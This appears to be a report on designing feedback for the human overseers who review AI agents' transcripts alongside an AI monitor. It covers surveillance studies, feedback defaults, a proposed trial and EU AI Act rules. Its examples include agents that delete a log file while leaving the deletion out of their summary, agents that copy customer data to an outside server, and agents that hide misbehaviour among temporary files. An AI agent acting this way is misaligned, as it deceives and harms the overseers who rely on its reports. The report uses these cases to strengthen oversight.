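Schlund and Zitek (2024), in *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy*, tested whether people react differently when software rather than a person watches them. In two of their four experiments, American students worked in groups over Zoom, listing themes for a theme park. Some believed a research assistant was monitoring and evaluating them. Others saw an account called "AI Technology Feed", which the researchers had created. After three minutes, the observer told the students they were not coming up with enough ideas. Each student then worked alone, listing attractions for the park.

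Students who believed that an AI system was watching them performed worse and criticised the surveillance more than students who believed a research assistant was watching. In the first experiment, the research assistant had met the students and entered their virtual room to deliver the message, so the two groups' experiences differed in several ways. The second experiment reduced these differences by showing each observer as a name without video and keeping both observers in the room throughout. Students who believed an AI was watching still performed worse, and they also felt they had less autonomy.

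Schlund and Zitek attribute this to people's beliefs about algorithms. Someone who expects software to ignore context may feel safe only when behaving as conventionally as possible. One student described trying to sit like a mannequin during exams monitored by an AI system. An overseer with the same worry might avoid a correct but unusual verdict, expecting the monitor to count it as a mistake.

Neither experiment had an unmonitored group, so we can't tell whether human surveillance helped or AI surveillance did harm. Both kinds of observer also gave criticism with no useful information. In the call-centre experiment by Tong and colleagues, employees who believed their feedback came from AI also did worse, but the AI system's more detailed comments more than made up for this. Useful content may therefore matter more than the source, although the students, who listed theme park rides for a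 few minutes, had no chance to find out whether the supposed AI was any good.

The purpose of monitoring may also matter. In another experiment, Schlund and Zitek asked 814 people to imagine working in a call centre. Participants reported less loss of autonomy and less intention to resist when AI surveillance was described as a way to help employees develop than when it was described as a way to evaluate them. This fits self-determination theory. Because the participants only imagined the job, the experiment shows how people think they would react, not how well they would work. Describing a monitor as developmental would probably stop helping if the company then used its scores to decide whom to dismiss.

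People may prefer being monitored by software to being watched by a person when the feedback is for their own use. Schlund and Zitek cite research by Raveendhran and Fast in which people felt more autonomous under a tracking system when its feedback came from an algorithm rather than a person, who might judge them. Overseers might similarly find it easier to read about their mistakes in a private report than to hear about them from a manager.

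### What people report and how well they perform

People's opinions of feedback can be a poor guide to how it affects their performance. The call-centre employees distrusted feedback they believed came from AI, although the AI system's comments were more useful than the managers'. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which people preferred AI systems that agreed with them too readily, and early evidence that people dislike interfaces designed to reduce over-reliance. Such an interface might make people record their own view before they see the AI system's recommendation. People notice the extra effort immediately but don't see the mistakes it prevents.

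Overseers are especially poorly placed to judge whether feedback has helped them. They usually can't tell whether they now miss fewer bad transcripts, because they don't know which ones they are missing, though they can tell whether a comment was clear, polite and prompt. Glickman and Sharot's participants also misjudged how much each algorithm had influenced them.

The tutor's request for comments in real time is reasonable, because quick comments are easier to connect with the conversation that prompted them, but it could be difficult to act on. In the laboratory, immediate feedback helped protect people's confidence from an AI system's influence, but it also seemed to make them more reluctant to report rare targets. Which effect would be stronger depends partly on how often the assistant misbehaves, and we couldn't tell from a tutor's enthusiasm for the comments. Comments that arrived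 before the tutor had finished a review would also be advice rather than feedback.

How overseers feel about monitoring matters even when their performance stays the same. Most experiments last minutes or hours, but stress could take much longer to affect an overseer's work or make them look for another job. Siegel and colleagues point out that many employees are monitored for hours a day over many years, so even small average effects may add up. If stress drove a company's most experienced overseers to quit, the accuracy scores of those who stayed would not reflect the loss.

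People report much more accurately on things they can observe directly. The tutors doubted that their comments were changing the assistant, and for the first two months they were right. Accuracy scores would not have revealed this problem, because a tutor can judge every conversation correctly even if nobody acts on those judgments.

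## Design choices for feedback to overseers

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* cites a theory by Sterz and colleagues that an effective overseer must be able to intervene, know enough to recognise risks, be in control of themselves (not exhausted, for example) and intend to do the job properly. Feedback mainly adds to an overseer's knowledge. Feedback on the tutors' accuracy, for example, would not have given them any influence over the learning assistant. A company should therefore find out why its overseers miss things before it turns on a monitor. If they have 15 seconds for each case, more time will probably help them more than feedback.

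### Seven decisions

If feedback does seem to be the remedy, the designer must make seven decisions. The table lists the main options and a recommended default for each.

| Decision | Options | Default |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as the right answer | The monitor's verdict, a manager's opinion or an independently established answer | An independently established answer; a disagreement with the monitor is only a query |
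| Which cases to comment on | Every disagreement, misses only or a selection | Planted test cases, plus a few suspected misses and needless flags |
| What the message contains | A score, the right answer or the evidence | The case, the evidence and a way to find such evidence next time |
| When it arrives | Before the overseer's verdict, straight after it or in a batch | After the verdict, in a batch at the end of the day |
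| Who sees it | The overseer, their manager or the whole team | The overseer; managers see only team totals |
| Whether it affects pay | Bonuses, penalties or neither | Neither |
| How an overseer disputes it | No procedure, a reply to the monitor or review by a person | Review by a person who sees neither verdict |

The default for right answers has the strongest support because it rests mostly on arithmetic. When bad transcripts are rare, most of a monitor's messages saying that an overseer missed a case can be wrong. A company can plant test cases to measure how often its monitor is right. Someone also has to write down what counts as a violation, which nobody had done for the tutors.

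Support for commenting on both kinds of mistake is weaker, because false alarms still rose with such comments in the experiment by Kunar and colleagues. Choosing cases well can also remove many of the monitor's own mistakes. In the earlier example, the monitor sent about 47 mistaken messages and seven correct ones about missed cases. Suppose that 40 of the mistaken messages were objections to agents deleting temporary files. If the company spot-checks each group of similar messages and withholds the group about temporary files, about half of the remaining messages will be right, instead of 13%. Somebody should still sample the withheld cases, in case an agent hides real misbehaviour among its temporary files.

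Kluger and DeNisi's result for correct solutions and Stone and Opel's experiment with artworks moderately support giving evidence rather than a score, but neither involved overseers.

Holding feedback until the overseer has given a verdict is well supported, since the more leading kinds of AI help made even practised fact-checkers less accurate. Sending feedback in a daily batch rather than immediately is much less certain to be the right choice, because the evidence that batches don't make people reluctant to report rare targets comes from a single publication. An overseer who watches agents live may also need immediate feedback to stay alert.

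No study has compared private and public feedback for overseers. The case for keeping feedback private by default rests on Butler's experiment with ranked grades and on the change in tennis officials' calls after public reversals began, and both results have other possible explanations. Comparison with strong colleagues may even help overseers with familiar work. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight of single outputs from *systemic oversight*, in which people look at many cases to improve the AI system or the way the work is organised. For systemic oversight, managers need to know what their overseers tend to miss, but team totals give them enough information.

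The main reason to keep feedback separate from pay is that any bonus or penalty can change how much evidence overseers require before they flag a problem. There is weaker evidence for another reason, that rewards crowd out people's own motivation.

The dispute procedure has the least evidence behind it, since neither the ICLR trial nor the call-centre trial tested one. But when many messages are wrong, disputes are one of the main ways a company can find out. The reviewer should read the transcript without knowing either verdict, to avoid the confirmation bias that Recchia and colleagues described. Overseers should not be penalized for losing a dispute. The company should also check some messages that nobody disputed, because overseers may have given up objecting.

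### A poor message rewritten

Suppose that an overseer receives this message:

> Your accuracy was 71%, below your team's average.

A better message would concern one of the transcripts behind that figure:

> You passed the transcript in case 14, but it may deserve another look. The directory listing at step 31 includes access.log, but the listing at step 58 does not, and the agent's summary doesn't mention a deletion. Comparing listings can reveal deletions that are missing from a summary. Reviewers checked the last 50 messages of this kind and confirmed 20. If you think the agent was allowed to delete the file, you can choose "Disagree". A colleague who can't see either verdict will then decide, and the result won't affect your record.

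The feedback no longer includes the accuracy percentage because it is uninformative and could easily mislead. If 20 of 1,000 transcripts are bad, an overseer with 71% accuracy has made 290 mistakes. At most 20 of these can be bad transcripts they missed, so at least 270 are harmless transcripts they flagged. An overseer who knows only that their accuracy is low may assume they are missing bad transcripts and start flagging even more. Most of the feedback messages to this overseer should be about harmless transcripts they flagged, written in the same form as the message about case 14.

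The revision adds the evidence and also removes the comparison with the team, because Butler's results suggest that a ranking can cancel the benefit of a helpful comment.

The new message identifies the case and the steps, so the overseer can check the claim in a minute or two. One of its sentences describes a method that also works for files other than access.log. A longer lesson might be worse, given the experiments in which pupils learned less from more elaborate feedback.

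The message uses "may deserve another look" instead of a verdict because the monitor is often wrong. It gives the monitor's track record, 20 out of 50, rather than the AI system's own estimate of its confidence. People's confidence tends to move toward the confidence an AI system displays, so the figure should be one that somebody has checked. The figure is still rough, since with 50 messages the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 28% to 54%. Reviewers must also check every message or a random sample, because a record based only on disputed messages would make the monitor look worse than it is.

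The last two sentences let the overseer disagree without risk. They also make clear that the monitor's report isn't the final answer, which matters most for new overseers, who have little experience to check it against.

### Two conflicts between goals

Overseers learn most about their own judgment when they decide alone and get the monitor's feedback later. But if an agent is about to copy customer data to an outside server, the overseer needs the alert immediately. Overseers who see alerts before deciding are taking the monitor's advice, and they may start to wait for that advice before making decisions.

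A company can often respond quickly and keep the overseer's judgment independent by sending urgent alerts to a second reviewer. The overseer records a verdict without seeing the monitor's, and the second reviewer immediately reads any transcript that the overseer passed and the monitor flagged. In the earlier example, the second reviewer would read about 54 transcripts and find seven bad ones, or about one in eight. If the reviewer instead reread everything the overseer had passed, about one in 117 would be bad.

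This doesn't work when one person watches a live agent. The software can pause the agent while the overseer decides, but the pause reveals that the monitor has objected. Preventing harm should come first in these cases, and the company should exclude them when it measures how well the overseer judges alone.

The other conflict is between using individual scores for training and using them to decide who keeps their job. Training works best when overseers admit doubts, take on difficult transcripts and dispute feedback they think is wrong. All of this becomes risky if they can lose their jobs over low scores. Yet a company can't responsibly ignore evidence that an overseer misses most of the dangerous cases.

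A company could keep the daily messages private and hold a separate assessment, announced in advance, with its own planted cases. If overseers needed as many planted cases for a reliable score as airport screeners did (about 214), the assessment would take about seven months at 30 planted cases a month. Until then, a worrying result would justify more training or a second reader, but not dismissal.

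Disciplining overseers can also misplace blame. The European Union's *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025) uses Madeleine Elish's term *moral crumple zone* for people who absorb the blame when a system fails, as the front of a car absorbs a crash. An overseer could become one if a company punished them for missing a transcript that the monitor had also missed.

### A trial of the design

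Nobody has tested this combination of defaults, but a trial with 240 trained overseers could do so. Researchers would randomly assign each person to one of four groups of 60:

- *no feedback*;
- *score*, a daily accuracy figure with the team's average;
- *own cases*, two messages a day like the one about case 14;
- *partner's cases*, the messages that somebody in the own-cases group received, with that person's transcripts attached.

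People in the last group would see the same examples as their partners but learn nothing about their own performance. Comparing them with the own-cases group would show whether feedback has to be personal.

The experiment would use only recorded transcripts, so that no live agent goes unchecked. Engineers would run the agent in a closed environment that logs everything it does. Two experts would then classify each recording under a written rule, without seeing the monitor's verdict. If they disagreed about a recording, researchers would analyse it separately rather than drop it, because a test without doubtful cases would be easier than overseers' real work.

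Overseers would take a two-week test without feedback, work for four weeks with their assigned kind of feedback, then take a similar test without it, and another two months later. Each test would have two parts, because one set of transcripts can't measure both sensitivity (d′) and the criterion (c) well. The first part would have 250 transcripts, only five of them bad, as in ordinary work. Five bad cases are too few to estimate one person's criterion well, but each group would judge 300 bad ones in total, enough to estimate the group's usual criterion. The second part would measure each person's sensitivity with 200 more transcripts, 40 of them bad. It has to come second because frequent bad cases make people flag more readily. Overseers would also rate their confidence in every verdict so that researchers could check calibration.

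The groups need to be fairly large. If overseers' true d′ varies with a standard deviation of 0.5, about 55 people per group would give the trial an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 between two groups. With 20 per group, it could reliably detect only differences of about 0.5 or more.

Researchers would make one message in five deliberately wrong and warn participants about this at the start, without saying which messages were wrong. For half of the people in the own-cases group, and therefore for their partners, the monitor would wrongly object to agents deleting their own temporary files. For the other half, it would wrongly object to agents downloading software from an approved server. Every test would include harmless transcripts of both kinds. If people who had read the wrong messages about temporary files flagged more of the temporary-file transcripts than the other half did,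 they would have learned the monitor's mistake. The transcripts could not explain the difference, because both halves would judge the same ones. Researchers could also compare how often overseers dispute wrong messages and correct ones.

Before the trial starts, the company should write down what it will conclude from each result.

| Result | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| d′ is highest in the own-cases group | Personal feedback teaches overseers something that examples alone do not |
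| d′ rises equally with own and partner's cases | The company can send everyone the same examples |
| c falls but d′ does not change | Overseers have only become more suspicious, which an instruction could achieve |
| d′ rises at first but not in the last test | The benefit fades once the feedback stops |
| False alarms rise on the transcripts that the wrong messages concerned | Overseers are absorbing the monitor's mistakes |

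More than one of these could happen at once. For instance, if d′ rose but false alarms on temporary files also increased, that would be a reason to improve the monitor before using it more widely.

### Legal limits in the European Union

If shared examples turned out to work as well as personal feedback, a company could also avoid many of the legal questions that arise when AI assesses workers. The EU's AI Act places its strictest duties, short of a ban, on *high-risk* AI systems, which Annex III says include those intended to "monitor and evaluate the performance and behaviour" of workers. An AI monitor that scores overseers probably fits this description. Annex III does not list coding agents that fix ordinary software, so the monitor could be high-risk even if the coding agent is not.

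Examples published by the European Commission suggest which systems count as high-risk. A law firm's system that scores associates and uses the scores to allocate work is high-risk. A parcel-tracking system that alerts only the responsible employee when a parcel leaves its route is not, because it supports the employee's work and monitors them only incidentally. The message about case 14 resembles the parcel alert, while a running accuracy score is closer to the law firm's system. The Commission also seems to exclude a tool that gives employees private feedback on voluntary training, but an AI monitor assesses real work, so keeping its feedback private may not be enough to keep it out of the high-risk category.

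The Act exempts some systems on the list that perform only minor tasks. The law firm Faegre Drinker writes in *Draft Commission guidelines on high risk AI implications for the workplace* that this exemption does not cover systems that profile people, which includes automatically evaluating their work performance. The Commission does apply it to a system that looks for inconsistencies in anonymised past hiring decisions. A monitor that studied anonymised verdicts to find what overseers as a group tend to miss might also qualify.

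Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to disregard or reverse its output and to stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on that output. If the monitor is high-risk, these requirements also apply to its verdicts on overseers, so somebody must be able to reject a report that an overseer missed a case. Paying overseers to agree with a monitor would work against the rule's purpose.

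A separate provision of the Act, Article 26(2), requires that overseers have competence, training, authority and support, as *EU AI Act human oversight* explains. Neither article requires feedback on overseers' accuracy or sets a minimum for it. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that it is still difficult to define when oversight is effective or when overseers recognise their own automation bias. Technical standards could fill this gap, but only one of those planned for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's regularly updated timeline, *AI Act* (2025).

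Most of these duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them in July, partly because the standards were late. The table shows the position in early December 2026.

| Rule | Status |
|---|---|
| Support for staff's understanding of AI (Article 4) | Applies now |
| Articles 14 and 26(2), for uses listed in Annex III | Apply from 2 December 2027 |
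| The same articles, for AI in regulated products | Apply from 2 August 2028 |
| Platform Work Directive | Deadline for national laws passed on 2 December 2026 |

Systems already on the market before the high-risk rules start to apply in December 2027 will be covered only if their design later changes significantly. A company that installs a monitor in 2027 could therefore avoid the rules for years. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even without such a change.

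Article 4 of the EU AI Act requires companies to take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, although since July they have not had to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. Teaching overseers how often their monitor is wrong and what it gets wrong would be an obvious way to do this. EU data-protection law also applies to the personal data that a monitor collects about overseers.

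The Platform Work Directive protects people who find work through digital platforms, such as delivery riders. It could cover freelancers who check AI outputs through such a platform, but not a company's ordinary employees. The directive gives platform workers the right to get information about automated systems, to have a human review significant decisions, and to contest decisions that affect their working conditions, according to The Brussels Times in *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers' status with sweeping new directive* (2026). Platforms must also give written reasons for suspending or terminating a worker's account, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips in *New EU Platform Work Directive Impacts Freelancers and Gig Economy*.

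A directive generally binds private companies only through national laws. Four of the 27 member states met the deadline for adopting them, according to *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery drivers* (Stawiska, 2026). *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) reports that Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had adopted theirs by the day before the deadline. For now, a freelance overseer's rights under the directive depend on the country. Where the rules apply, a platform that suspended someone over an unexplained accuracy score of 71% would struggle to give the required reasons.
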